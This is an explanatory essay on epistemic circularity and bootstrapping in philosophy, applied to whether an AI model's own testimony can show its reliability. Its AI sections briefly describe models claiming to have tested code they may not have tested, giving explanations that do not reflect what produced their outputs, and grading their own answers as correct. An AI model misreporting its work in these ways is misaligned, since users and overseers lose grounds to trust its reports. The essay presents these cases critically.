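# Epistemic circularity: can an AI system's own testimony show that it is reliable?

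## What it means to check a source by its own word

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote that it is absurd to try to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. Philosophers now use the term "epistemic circularity" for this kind of procedure, in which the evidence that a source deserves trust comes from the source itself. ("Epistemic" means "relating to knowledge.") A source here is anything whose outputs people take as information, such as a witness, a fuel gauge, eyesight or an AI model. This old problem in the theory of knowledge has also become a practical one, because people now ask AI models how sure they are, why they gave an answer and whether their work is correct, and then act on the reply.

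Asking the man whether he is honest is useless because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out, he would say yes either way. Reid was arguing against Descartes, who had raised the doubt that some malignant being might have given him his senses, memory and reason to mislead him. Descartes tried to remove the doubt by proving that there is a God who does not deceive, but he had to use his reason to construct the proof. Reid replied that if reason deceives people, it can deceive them in that proof too, and if they may trust it there without independent evidence that it is reliable, they may trust it elsewhere without such evidence. He thought people have to trust their faculties until God gives them new ones with which to judge the old.

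Two centuries later, the American philosopher William Alston named this difficulty "epistemic circularity" in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles* (1985), while discussing Reid's remarks on taking our faculties' "own testimony for their veracity". Here, "testimony" means any output that someone takes as evidence because of the source it came from. A needle on a dial and an AI model can both give testimony in this sense, and neither has to believe anything to do so.

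### The track-record argument

The simplest way to support a source is to point to its record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, takes sense perception as the source and asks what such an argument would look like. Someone looks out of the kitchen window and comes to believe that there is a goldfinch outside. Was the belief true? The obvious way to find out is to go and look. Repeat this for a large and carefully chosen sample of beliefs, and the argument goes as follows:

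1. At one time, a person came to believe through the senses that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was a goldfinch outside the window.
2. At a second time, a person came to believe through the senses that there was a tree ahead, and there was a tree ahead.
3. The sample continues in this way, and 97% of the beliefs in it turn out true.
4. Therefore, sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

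An argument is logically circular when its conclusion is also one of its premises, as in "p, therefore p". This argument isn't logically circular, because its first three lines are about goldfinches, trees and the like, not the reliability of the senses, and the step to line 4 is an ordinary generalisation from a sample. The problem is in the second half of each line, after the "and". Somebody had to use their sight to find out that the goldfinch really was there.

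Sending a second person to the window doesn't help, because that person also has to look. A camera only postpones the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph, and using another instrument to read the photograph means someone has to read that instrument. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could work out where the goldfinch must have been, as astronomers worked out Neptune's position before anyone had seen it. The scientists would still have needed their senses to collect the data. He finds the same circle in less direct arguments, such as that the senses must be reliable because they let people make successful predictions or because different observers agree. People still have to use their senses to check whether a prediction succeeded and to hear what other observers report.

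So anyone who puts the argument forward is already relying on the senses in practice, even if the thought "my senses are reliable" has never crossed their mind. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, turn this into a definition. An argument is epistemically circular for a given thinker when three conditions hold: its conclusion is that some source is reliable, the thinker believes at least one of the premises as a result of using that source, and the thinker would not have been justified in believing those premises without using it. (Alston himself thought that an argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion, which other philosophers dispute.)

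The words "for a given thinker" matter because the circularity depends on who is using the argument, not on its wording. The same four lines would be good evidence for a being who had some other way of finding out about goldfinches. Alston suspects that humans have no other way. He calls a source "basic" when every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to rely on the source itself. Perception, memory and reasoning are plausible examples. A fuel gauge is not basic, and neither is an AI model answering a question that people can look up. Circularity may be unavoidable for everyone when a source is basic, but otherwise it usually means that someone skipped an available check.

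The word "reliable" in line 4 also needs defining, because a source can be reliable in some situations and not in others. Alston calls a source reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the sorts of situation in which it normally operates, and he notes that the answer may depend on how one describes the source. The belief that there is a tree ahead can be described as a belief about a tree based on how a tree looks, a belief about a nearby tree based on sense experience, or a belief about one's surroundings based on sense experience, and these three ways of forming beliefs may well differ in how often they lead to the truth. In what follows, a source's reliability is therefore the share of its outputs, on a stated kind of question, that are true. An AI model might get 95% of questions about capital cities right but only 60% of questions about whether its own last answer was correct,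 so the first figure can't be used to estimate the second.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge and Raymond's islander

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel moved the problem from the senses as a whole to a single instrument, where circularity is much harder to excuse. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works well, but she has no evidence that it does. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it recently. In Barnett's (2013) version of the story, from *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, the gauge reads "full" on Day One, so Roxanne believes that the tank is full. She combines this belief with the reading and infers that the gauge was right. On Day Two it reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and counts another correct reading. By the end of Day Ten she has counted every reading as correct, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

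Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, breaks one day of this reasoning into three steps: the gauge reads "F"; the tank is full; so the reading matches the contents of the tank. Roxanne inferred the second step from the first, so she would have found a match whatever the gauge read, even if it had been stuck at "full" for all ten days. The problem remains even if she doesn't have to generalise from ten days of readings. Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne somehow knows in advance that the gauge is either reliable or wrong every time. She could then conclude from a single reading that it is reliable.

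Roxanne's procedure is called bootstrapping. She builds up a record of successes for a source by trusting its outputs one at a time, then infers from the record that the source is reliable. She never puts a dipstick in the tank, which would be an independent check. Titelbaum fairly complains that writers on the case explain very little about what "independent" requires. Two conditions seem to matter most: the check must be able to contradict the source, and its errors must not follow the source's errors. A dipstick meets both conditions, because a faulty float in the tank can throw off the gauge without affecting the dipstick. A second gauge wired to the same float would fail the second condition.

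Barnett compares Roxanne with Raymond, who uses a shorter method. Raymond is visiting an island of knights, knaves and fools. Asked a yes-or-no question, a knight answers correctly, a knave answers incorrectly, and a fool picks an answer at random. Raymond meets an islander and doesn't know which type he is, so he asks him whether he is a knight. The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him. But a knave would also have said yes, because that is the incorrect answer for him, and a fool might have. How much the islander's answer should change Raymond's confidence, if at all, is a question for probability theory, but the answer plainly doesn't entitle him to the confidence he ends up with.

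Barnett calls this second procedure self-verification, which means believing that a source is reliable because the source says it is. It differs from bootstrapping in what the testimony is about. Raymond's islander speaks about his own reliability, whereas Roxanne's gauge indicates only the fuel level and she adds the claim about reliability herself. A rule against believing what sources say about themselves would therefore block Raymond's reasoning but not Roxanne's. The question in Barnett's title is whether one fault underlies both procedures. Roxanne's result also looks more respectable than Raymond's. He has one stranger's word, while she has a table of ten observations with a success rate, which a person who saw only the table could easily mistake for the result of a test.

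### Where a language model's statements about itself come from

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, one is selected, and the process repeats. Developers train the model in two broad stages. In the first, they use a huge body of text, much of it by human writers, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that it gives a higher probability to the word or part of a word that actually came next. In the second, people write good answers for the model to imitate, human raters or other AI models pick the better of two answers, and automatic tests can reward answers in mathematics and programming. Developers then adjust the numbers again to make answers like the chosen or rewarded ones more probable.

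Either stage can lead a model to produce sentences about itself without inspecting itself. People often write "I'm fairly sure" and "I double-checked this", so the first stage makes these phrases probable where a person would have used them. If raters in the second stage prefer answers that end with an assurance, assurances become more common, whether or not the work behind them improves. Developers also train in particular facts, such as the model's name and the company that made it. When the model later gives its name correctly, the statement is true in the way that "accurate to 2%" on a gauge's dial may be true, because the manufacturer printed it there and not because the gauge measured its own accuracy. The fact that a sentence begins with "I" and sounds like a report is therefore no evidence that it is one, although training could in principle reward accurate self-description and so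 produce some statements that do depend on what goes on inside the model.

### Three kinds of evidence about AI models

When people decide how far to trust an AI model, much of their evidence comes from AI models, including the models' assessments of themselves. A user asks a chatbot when a certain bridge opened, and it gives a date and adds, "I am 90% sure". A programmer asks for a fix to a faulty program, and the model supplies one and adds, "I tested the code and it works". A user who takes either statement at face value is in Raymond's position, though the two need different checks. Nobody can test the 90% on a single date. That takes many answers given with the same figure, about nine in ten of which should be right. A log of the commands the model ran would usually show whether it tested the code, and the programmer can also run the tests.

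Explanations are a less obvious case. Suppose a recruiter gives a model two job applications, and the model ranks one applicant first and gives her longer experience as the reason. Without trusting the model, the recruiter can read both applications, confirm that she has more experience and decide that experience is a good reason to prefer her. But the explanation alone doesn't show whether experience produced the ranking. The model may have ranked her first because her application came first in the file. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output. A reader who assumes that an explanation is faithful because it sounds sensible is relying on the model's word about itself. Faithfulness matters most for the next pair of applicants, because a recruiter who believes that the model ranks by experience will expect it to do so again.

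The third kind of evidence is a track record that a model has graded. Suppose a company collects 1,000 of its customer-service chatbot's answers and has a language model, called the judge, mark each one right or wrong. The judge marks 940 of them right, and the company reports 94% accuracy. Each answer marked right supplies a line of the kind in Alston's argument, which says that the chatbot gave a certain answer and that the answer was correct. If the judge is the same model as the chatbot, both halves of the line rest on the same source, and the company is doing what Roxanne did. If that model learned the wrong refund period from an outdated web page, it can give customers the wrong period and then mark the answer right. A judge from a different developer may catch the error, unless it was trained on the same page. An employee can check the chatbot independently by comparing fifty of its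 answers with the company's written refund policy, as a driver can check a fuel gauge with a dipstick.

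## Whether a circular argument can justify trust in a source

The employee with the refund policy can escape the circle, but philosophers have argued mostly about people who can't, or who can and don't. They disagree about whether someone can have good reason to believe that a source is reliable when all her evidence for its reliability comes from that source. Alston thought that she sometimes can. His critics reply that this makes knowledge far too easy to get, but they have had trouble ruling out such reasons without also ruling out much of what people ordinarily know.

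### Alston's answer

Philosophers call a belief "justified" when the person who holds it has adequate support for it. According to Alston, the support has to be good, but the person doesn't have to know that it is good. The simplest theory of this type is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if and only if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. A toddler with normal eyesight who sees a dog is justified in believing that there is a dog, even though she has never wondered whether eyesight is reliable.

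In the goldfinch argument, this means that if eyesight is in fact reliable, the observer's belief that there was a goldfinch outside is justified, and so are her other observations. Generalising from a good sample is also reliable, so her belief that the senses are reliable is justified too. She gains this justified belief even though she used her senses throughout.

Lynch and Silva reconstruct Alston's reason for wanting this result. He held that people can support the reliability of the senses only by argument, and that every such argument is circular. If people needed a justified belief that the senses are reliable before they could trust any observation, no observation would be justified. So he denied that they need this belief first.

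But a fortune-teller can reason in the same way. If crystal-gazing is reliable, a gazer who confirms her visions with more visions has a justified belief that it is reliable. Alston acknowledged this, writing that his result offers "a stone instead of bread". Someone who wants to know which sources to trust learns only that a source can support itself if it is reliable, which is as true of the crystal ball as of eyesight. Alston had earlier thought that a person who was unsure about her senses could use the argument to reassure herself, but by 2006 he conceded that it "will not settle the question" for anyone who is unsure.

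These remarks seem inconsistent, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Alston used "show" in two senses. A birdwatcher with good eyes can show that eyesight is reliable in the sense that she has a good argument with justified premises. She can't show it to someone who doubts eyesight, because that person will also doubt her premises. This reading makes Alston consistent, but it also means that whether her argument is good depends on whether her eyes are reliable, and if she doubts that they are, the argument can't help her find out.

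### Knowledge that comes too easily

The American philosopher Richard Fumerton thought that circular arguments fail to justify trust, as well as failing to persuade. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote in 1995, and he said the same of memory and of induction (reasoning from observed cases to a general conclusion). He was criticizing externalism, the family of theories, including reliabilism, on which a belief can be justified by facts that the believer has no way of noticing. He argued that if externalism allows such circular reasoning, it is false.

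Alston could disagree about that, but Vogel's story of Roxanne and her fuel gauge makes disagreement harder. In the story, the gauge, Roxanne's eyesight, her deductions and her generalising are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that by the end of her ten days she has learned that the gauge is reliable. Few philosophers can accept that, and a stubborn audience can't explain why her argument fails, since no one in the story doubts the gauge.

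Titelbaum points out that nobody in this debate defends reliabilism in quite such a simple form. Under a common refinement, a belief loses its justification when the person has evidence against its source. This doesn't help here, because Roxanne has no evidence for or against her gauge.

In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen argued that the difficulty extends well beyond reliabilism. It arises for any theory that rejects the principle, which he calls KR, that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable. Such a theory allows what he calls "basic knowledge", which someone gets from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. Roxanne can then bootstrap, because she can first know what is in the tank and then work out the gauge's reliability.

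KR is false according to many theories. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alston, Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick, James Pryor and Ernest Sosa among the philosophers who reject it, though they disagree about much else. Some philosophers hold that a perceptual experience can give a person knowledge without support from beliefs about how reliable such experiences are. Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, calls this view dogmatic foundationalism and finds the same problem in it.

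A simple deduction can yield easy knowledge more quickly than bootstrapping. Suppose a woman sees that a wall is red. If the wall is red, it isn't a white wall with a red light shining on it. So she can apparently deduce, without checking the lamps, that no red light is misleading her, even though a white wall under a red light would have looked just the same.

KR as it stands is too weak to solve the problem, although accepting it looks like the obvious solution. It doesn't specify which piece of knowledge has to come first. Coherentists, for example, hold that beliefs become knowledge together, once a person's whole system of beliefs fits together well enough. On their view, Roxanne comes to know what was in the tank and that the gauge is reliable at the same moment, so she never breaks KR. This changes only the moment at which her beliefs become knowledge and, as the American philosopher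 James Van Cleve objected, she has still gone through exactly the same steps.

Sosa's theory faces a similar objection. He distinguishes "animal knowledge", which is true belief from a reliable source, from "reflective knowledge", which also requires a coherent view of one's sources and their reliability. Reflective knowledge satisfies KR by definition. But a person can get animal knowledge of a source's reliability by bootstrapping, and her beliefs may then cohere well enough to count as reflective knowledge too. Cohen and Van Cleve both objected that learning that a source is reliable in this way is no harder than before.

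### The problem of the criterion

To keep Roxanne out, the principle has to say that she must know the gauge to be reliable first, and that she must know it independently of anything she learns from the gauge. For a fuel gauge this sounds like common sense. If the same rule covers every source, though, it combines badly with another claim that also sounds like common sense:

1. A person can know that a belief from a source is true only if she first knows that the source is reliable.
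2. A person can know that a source is reliable only if she first knows that some beliefs from it are true.

By these rules nobody can know anything. Roxanne can't use the gauge until she has tested it, so she fetches a dipstick. She needs her eyes to read it, and by the first rule she must already know that they are reliable. She could test them with another source, but she would have to test that one too. Her sources are limited, so she eventually comes back to one she was trying to test. The ancient sceptics who followed Pyrrho made a version of this argument, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, sets out a modern version for perception and finds each half reasonable before any theorising.

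The rule meant to prevent circularity therefore creates a worse circle. Alston's argument at least starts from observations, but under these two rules each piece of knowledge requires the other first, so no observation can ever count.

Reid rejects the second rule. He held that people know without inference that their faculties are reliable, and that a further faculty, common sense, gives them this knowledge. But if they must know that common sense is reliable before they can rely on it, they face the same problem again. If they may instead learn of its reliability from common sense itself, Reid has allowed a shorter circle than Roxanne's, like believing in a guru because he says he is reliable, without even collecting a list of his predictions.

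Van Cleve drew the opposite lesson in his 2003 paper *Is Knowledge Easy — or Impossible?*, arguing that knowledge is easy. If forbidding circular support for a source requires rules under which nobody knows anything, he would rather permit such support. He was one of the few philosophers willing to do so even in Roxanne's case.

Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, finds difficulties both in requiring prior justification for trusting a source and in doing without it. The requirement asks too much of ordinary people. A young child who sees a red cube knows that a red cube is there, although she may be unable even to form a thought about the reliability of her eyesight. But Altschul also finds it obvious that someone who relies on her perception alone to vouch for that perception has reasoned irresponsibly. If avoiding scepticism means giving up that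 conviction, he doesn't see why scepticism would be any harder to tolerate.

However, Van Cleve's dilemma is strongest when applied to the senses as a whole. It is much less clear that rejecting Roxanne's conclusion about one fuel gauge must lead to scepticism about everything.

### Where Roxanne's reasoning could stop

Barnett breaks Roxanne's case into four claims:

1. Her belief on Day One that the tank is full is justified.
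2. If that belief is justified, so is her belief that the gauge was correct on Day One.
3. If that belief is justified, so is her belief that the gauge made no errors on Days One to Ten.
4. If that belief is justified, so is her belief that the gauge is reliable.

Together, the four claims imply that Roxanne is justified in believing that her gauge is reliable. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject at least one of them, and rejecting any of them has a drawback.

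In claim 2, Roxanne believes that the tank is full and sees that the dial reads "full", from which it follows that the dial is correct. Philosophers have grounds for saying that justification doesn't always pass along a valid inference, and the red wall is the usual example. Arguably, the woman can't become justified in ruling out a red light by deducing its absence from the wall's colour, because she needed some justification for ruling it out before she could trust the colour. But in that case she does have justification, from somewhere else. To reject claim 2, one has to say that Roxanne has no justification from anywhere for believing that the dial is correct, even though she is justified in believing that the tank is full and the dial reads "full".

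It would be absurd for Roxanne to disbelieve that the dial is right or to suspend judgement about it. Barnett suggests that for any claim, a person can justifiably take at least one attitude, whether belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. If so, she can justifiably believe that the dial is right, and claim 2 stands. Pryor told Barnett he would deny that such an attitude always exists, but then Roxanne is unjustified whichever attitude she takes.

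A more promising way to reject claim 2 is to make justification relative to the possibilities a person is considering. When Roxanne reads the dial, she is considering only possibilities in which needle and tank agree, such as a full tank with the needle at "full". When she asks whether the gauge is right, she adds possibilities in which they disagree, and her justification doesn't cover those. Titelbaum grants that such a theory can block the reasoning. Its drawback is that Roxanne can't use her justified belief about the fuel to answer whether the gauge is right, even though the answer follows directly from that belief and what she sees.

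Altschul also rejects this step, but for a different reason. He distinguishes "entitlement", which a working faculty can give a belief even if the believer couldn't state any reasons for it, from "justification", which comes from reasons the believer can access. He applies this distinction to a man who bootstraps using his own perception rather than a gauge. Altschul argues that the man's perceptual beliefs are properly supported, but that this support doesn't carry over to the conclusion that his experience was accurate.

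One objection to claim 3 is that small risks add up, but Barnett replies that ten days are too few for this to matter much. An author may be justified in believing each statement in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. Roxanne might likewise be justified about each day but not about all ten. But if a reliable gauge is right 99.9% of the time, it has a 99% chance of being right on all ten days. Someone who is entitled to treat each reading as coming from a reliable gauge should therefore be very confident that there were no errors.

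The remaining claim, claim 4, is the step from a perfect record to reliability. Barnett tests it with a miscalibrated gauge that is wrong 99.99999% of the time. With one reading a day, Roxanne would have to live about 19,000 years to have an even chance of seeing it give a single correct reading. So if she is justified in believing that her gauge was correct on Day One, she can hardly keep an open mind about whether it is a gauge of this kind. A useless gauge that picks at random among five readings has a (1/5)¹⁰ chance of being right ten days in a row, or about one in ten million. That is roughly the miscalibrated gauge's chance of being right on any one day. So if she is justified in believing that her gauge gave ten correct readings, she can't keep an open mind about whether it is the useless gauge either.

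The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg would nevertheless stop the reasoning at this step, at least on Barnett's reading of him. Weisberg's 2010 paper *Bootstrapping in General* proposes a rule called "No Feedback". Roughly, conclusions drawn from some evidence can't support a further claim more strongly than the original evidence does. Roxanne's list of dial readings doesn't by itself give her a reason to think the gauge is reliable, so adding beliefs about the tank that she got from the same list can't give her one either.

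Weisberg's rule describes very well what went wrong, but philosophers dispute whether it forbids too much. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning is neither warranted nor welcome, and that fairly modest restrictions, taken from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to save reliabilism from the objection. The rule also does not answer Barnett's question of what else Roxanne should think of the gauge if she is justified in believing that it was right ten times out of ten. In response to an objection from the philosopher Roger White, Weisberg allowed that he might have to reject claim 2 instead.

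Vogel returned to the problem in *Epistemic Bootstrapping* (2008), which treats gauges differently from basic ways of reasoning. He accepts claim 4 for Roxanne, so he has to block her reasoning at an earlier step. He rejects the counterpart of claim 4 for someone who bootstraps with a basic rule of inference. According to Altschul, part of his reason is that "reliable" means more than "has been right so far". A reliable process would also give mostly true beliefs if things had gone somewhat differently, and a perfect record doesn't logically guarantee that. Vogel can therefore say that someone is justified in believing that a process has a perfect record but not that it is reliable, without denying that people are justified in believing what their justified beliefs entail. He still has to give up the similar principle for strong inductive arguments, which is a serious drawback because people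 rely on that principle whenever they learn from experience.

Barnett rejects claim 1. Roxanne was never justified in believing that the tank was full, because she had no prior justification for thinking that the gauge was reliable, so the beliefs she inferred from it were unjustified too. He thinks the mistake is to believe a doubtful source about anything, including fuel, and that using the source to check itself is not specially wrong. For gauges, strangers and similar sources, this seems to require giving up less than the other three rejections do. Roxanne must give up her beliefs about her fuel, but she had no good reason for them, and she could check the fuel with a dipstick.

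### What a circular argument can't do

Pryor and Peter Markie suggest that a circular argument may be perfectly good but useless in a dispute. On Lynch and Silva's account, offering someone a reason means offering something she would recognise as a reason if she reasoned consistently from her own principles. A person who doubts the senses won't recognise an observation as a reason to trust them. If every argument for a basic source is circular, nobody can defend that source to someone who challenges it. Lynch and Silva compare this with being unable to defend one's basic moral principles to anyone, which would also trouble people who have to make decisions together.

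They then argue that the damage must extend beyond debate. In their example, Susan forms beliefs as most people do. When Sally seems to see a lake, she concludes that there is no lake and that she is inside a computer simulation, but she gets by because she always acts as if the lake were there. Susan, who has read Alston, supports her own method with a track-record argument, then realises that Sally could do the same for hers. Troubled, Susan stops believing that her perception is reliable.

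Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame Susan for suspending judgement about whether perception is reliable. But if Alston is right, her argument does justify trust in perception, and since she knows his theory, she justifiably believes that it does. She is then suspending judgement about perception's reliability while believing that she has justification for believing in it, which Lynch and Silva call a kind of hypocrisy that deserves blame. These claims can't all be true, and they think the one most likely to be false is Alston's claim that circular arguments can justify. The weak point in their argument is the intuition that Susan is blameless. A defender of Alston could answer that she has lost confidence without good reason, since Sally hasn't given her any evidence that perception is unreliable.

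The American philosopher Michael Bergmann distinguishes between such cases in his 2004 paper *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign*. He considers circularity malignant when a person seriously doubts the source or ought to doubt it. Suppose someone has reason to think her colour vision has gone wrong. She then loses her justification for believing that the tomato is red and the grass is green. She can't regain it by listing all the times when the tomato looked red and was red, because the beliefs on that list have lost their justification too. Where no such doubt arises, Bergmann thinks a circular argument can be benign and can give knowledge.

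Bergmann is surely right about the malignant cases. A user who has good reason to think that a chatbot invents references can't justify trusting it by asking it whether the references are real. His view of the benign cases is less convincing. Roxanne is ignorant about her gauge rather than doubtful of it, and her ignorance hardly seems to make her reasoning any better. His account also leaves circular arguments with little practical use, because the people most likely to want to test a source already have doubts about it.

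Titelbaum offers a diagnosis that does cover Roxanne. An old idea about evidence says that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. Roxanne's can't count against the gauge, because she knows before she starts that she will score every reading as correct. Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" and defines it exactly. Someone plans to investigate a claim, *p*, between an earlier time 1 and a later time 2. Write J for "is justified for her", K for "she knows that" and ¬ for "not", with numbers for the times. The investigation is no-lose if three conditions hold:

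1. At the earlier time she isn't justified in believing the claim: ¬J₁*p*.
2. At the earlier time she knows that she won't end up justified in believing that the claim is false: K₁(¬J₂¬*p*).
3. At the earlier time she knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it: K₁(*p* → J₂*p*).

In his example, a king has heard a rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The source is unreliable, so the King isn't justified in believing it. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, which must be true if he is a seducer and convincingly invented if he isn't. The penalty for disobeying is death, and Italian nobles who know the truth are there to expose him, so the King knows that he will hear tales of conquests either way. The rumour happens to be correct, and all the tales are true.

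A theory that lets the King believe each tale because it comes from a reliable speaker implies that he can now justifiably believe the rumour. If he knows that the theory is correct, his evening meets all three conditions. Titelbaum finds this absurd, since nobody should gain justification by arranging to receive favourable evidence, even when the evidence turns out to be true. It would also give the King a strange reason to sit through the performance, since hearing what he already knows he will hear might turn a baseless rumour into a justified belief.

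Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis in 2000 but did not adopt it. He pointed out that a person's way of knowing that she is conscious can't give the answer "no" either, and that nobody thinks anything is wrong with it. Titelbaum answers that this isn't a no-lose investigation because it never meets the first condition, since anyone able to run the check is already justified in believing that she is conscious.

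Scepticism rules out no-lose investigations because it allows no justification at all. So does the view that people may lack justification for what follows from their justified beliefs. Titelbaum's most interesting candidate is the principle that a person who lacks justification for a claim is always justified in believing that she lacks it. Suppose the King still had no justification for the rumour at the end of the evening. Under this principle, he would be justified in believing that he had none, and by the third condition he would then have reason to think the rumour false. The second condition excludes that, so he must end the evening with justification. But he could have worked this out beforehand, and someone who is justified in expecting to have justification for a claim normally has it already. That contradicts the first condition, so the principle rules out no-lose investigations.

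An externalist can't easily accept the principle, because on externalist theories people often can't tell whether their beliefs are justified. Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must probably give up either externalism or the idea that justification extends to what follows from justified beliefs. He also replies to Van Cleve. Someone might accept bootstrapping to avoid scepticism, since the dislike of bootstrapping is recent, but the conviction that a test must involve some risk of failure goes back at least to Francis Bacon.

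This diagnosis leaves room for circular checks that a source could fail. For example, Goldman noted that if eyesight went wrong at random, people's visual beliefs would contradict one another on a massive scale, and people would notice. But this check might miss systematic errors, because they could agree with one another perfectly.

Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, defends some circular arguments. He argues that nobody can show memory to be reliable without using memory. If that kind of circularity were always vicious, nobody could argue convincingly that anything is reliable, even a car. A driver who says that her car always starts is relying on her memory of the mornings when it did. Steup therefore sorts bootstrapping, the use of a source to support its own reliability, by how people do it. Using a crystal ball to confirm the crystal ball is foolish, because the ball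 is plainly unreliable to begin with. Calling a witness reliable only because he says so is dogmatic. But a listener can also judge a witness by his long and detailed account, and Steup thinks this is benign when the listener does it critically.

In the benign case, the source is like a witness in court who talks for three hours about times, places and people. He has many chances to contradict himself, and a listener checking for contradictions may find some. Roxanne never uses her gauge in a way that could expose a contradiction. Steup claims only that a consistent story can be evidence. That evidence is limited, because a careful liar could also stay consistent for three hours.

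### One's own faculties and other sources

In Steup's example, people can't test their memory without relying on it. Someone who checks her memory against a diary has to remember that the diary is hers and what she was looking for. A fuel gauge, by contrast, can be tested without relying on the gauge itself. Several philosophers have tried to use this difference to justify treating a person's own faculties more leniently than other sources.

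The philosopher Crispin Wright argued in 2004 that people are entitled to assume, without evidence, that perception is reliable. He reasoned that all inquiry requires some assumptions of this kind, and that refusing to make them would bring only "cognitive paralysis". As Titelbaum notes, Wright doesn't extend this entitlement to the gauge, so Roxanne would need evidence before relying on it. This position is attractive because it avoids the problem of the criterion without endorsing Roxanne's reasoning. Duncan Pritchard objected that Wright's argument seems to show only that trusting perception is practical. A sceptic can agree that people have to trust their senses to get through the day and still ask what reason they have to think their senses accurate. Alston had defended trust in the senses on openly practical grounds in 1993, but later gave up that defence.

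Keith DeRose, an American philosopher, suggested in defence of Descartes that when a faculty passes its own test, the result may count somewhat in its favour, because a person who uses reasoning to examine her reasoning might discover that it is unreliable. Barnett replies that this doesn't help against the doubt that worried Descartes, because a malicious being who designed human reason to deceive people would have made sure that it passed.

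Barnett suggests that people may be justified in using their faculties without first being justified in believing them reliable, although this isn't true of gauges and witnesses. If so, they can also use those faculties to check the faculties themselves, since on his account Roxanne's only mistake was trusting an unverified source in the first place. He sketches this idea here and argues for it elsewhere. One consideration in its favour is that Roxanne can read her dial and then decide how much the reading is worth, whereas nobody can assess all of their own reasoning that way, because the assessment would take more reasoning.

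As with the gauge, a person can read an AI model's answer, understand it and still ask whether to believe it. She can usually check it too, even when she couldn't have produced it herself. For instance, if a model writes a mathematical proof that no human would have found, a separate and much simpler program may be able to check every line.

Trust is harder to justify when a model answers questions that people can't check independently. On those questions the model would be "basic" in Alston's sense, as perception is, because only its own answers could support its reliability. Wright's reason for trusting perception is that we can't investigate anything without it. That reason wouldn't apply to the model, because people who don't trust it on these questions only go without answers to them. The model's record on questions that people can check may give some support, but only if the two kinds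 of question are alike in the relevant ways, and the model's assurance that they are would itself be testimony from the source in question.

On a reliabilist theory, the users' beliefs would be justified if the model was in fact right often enough. But users of an unreliable model could make the same claim, as could a crystal-ball gazer, and neither group of users could tell whether its model was reliable. The users would have grounds for trying out the answers where a mistake would do little harm, or for looking for new ways to test them, but not for treating the model's reliability as established.

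Alston offered his old practical defence for habits of belief that people could abandon "only with extreme difficulty". It might eventually seem to fit such a model, because people could come to depend on one that heavily. But their dependence would not make its answers more accurate, and a society organised around crystal balls could use the same argument to defend them.

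## How much an unverified source's word is worth

If Barnett is right, Roxanne shouldn't believe her gauge until she has some reason to think it reliable, but she shouldn't ignore it either. Ignoring a source makes sense only if you know it does no better than chance, and Roxanne doesn't know that. She should give the gauge's readings some weight, but not enough to believe them, and Barnett uses probability theory to work out how much.

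### Expected reliability

The theory deals in credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Take a source that either is always right or guesses at random between yes and no, and a listener who considers these two possibilities equally likely. She is about to ask it a yes-or-no question. There is a ½ chance that the source is perfect, in which case its answer will be right. There is a ½ chance that it guesses, in which case its answer has a ½ chance of being right. Her credence that the answer will be right should therefore be

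½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Barnett calls this figure the source's expected reliability, a name also found in Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), where White had arrived at it independently. The general formula is

ER = Σₙ Pr(Rel = n%) × n%.

ER stands for expected reliability, Rel for the source's true reliability, and Pr(…) for the listener's credence in what is inside the brackets. To get ER, she multiplies each reliability n% that she thinks possible by her credence in it, then adds up the results (Σₙ). Expected reliability is thus an average in which likelier possibilities count for more.

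A source that she knows to be 75% reliable has the same expected reliability as the doubtful source, and a single answer from it is worth just as much. The two sources differ when she relies on many answers. The source known to be 75% reliable has only about a 6% chance of getting ten questions in a row right, whereas the doubtful source has a 50% chance, because it may be perfect. If she asks the doubtful source ten questions, she will probably get either ten right answers or about five, without knowing which.

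So far the source hasn't answered. Write p for a statement such as "it will rain", ¬p for its denial, and S(p) for the source's answering that p is true. The upright line in Pr(p | S(p)) means "given that", so the whole expression is the listener's credence in p once the source has answered p. That answer is right exactly when p is true. Her credence in p should therefore equal the source's expected reliability, unless the fact that it answered p rather than ¬p makes a difference to how likely it is to be right. Barnett's neutrality condition excludes such a difference:

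Pr(p | S(p)) = Pr(¬p | S(¬p)).

On a neutral question, then, Pr(p | S(p)) = ER, and the source in the example deserves a credence of ¾.

Barnett proves that neutrality can fail in only two ways. One is that p was more likely than ¬p, or less likely, before the source answered. The other is that the source is biased, as a medical test is if it gives a healthy patient the wrong result more often than a sick one. If there is no bias but p wasn't a fifty-fifty matter to begin with, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, gives

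Pr(p | S(p)) = ER × Pr(p) / [ER × Pr(p) + (1 − ER) × Pr(¬p)].

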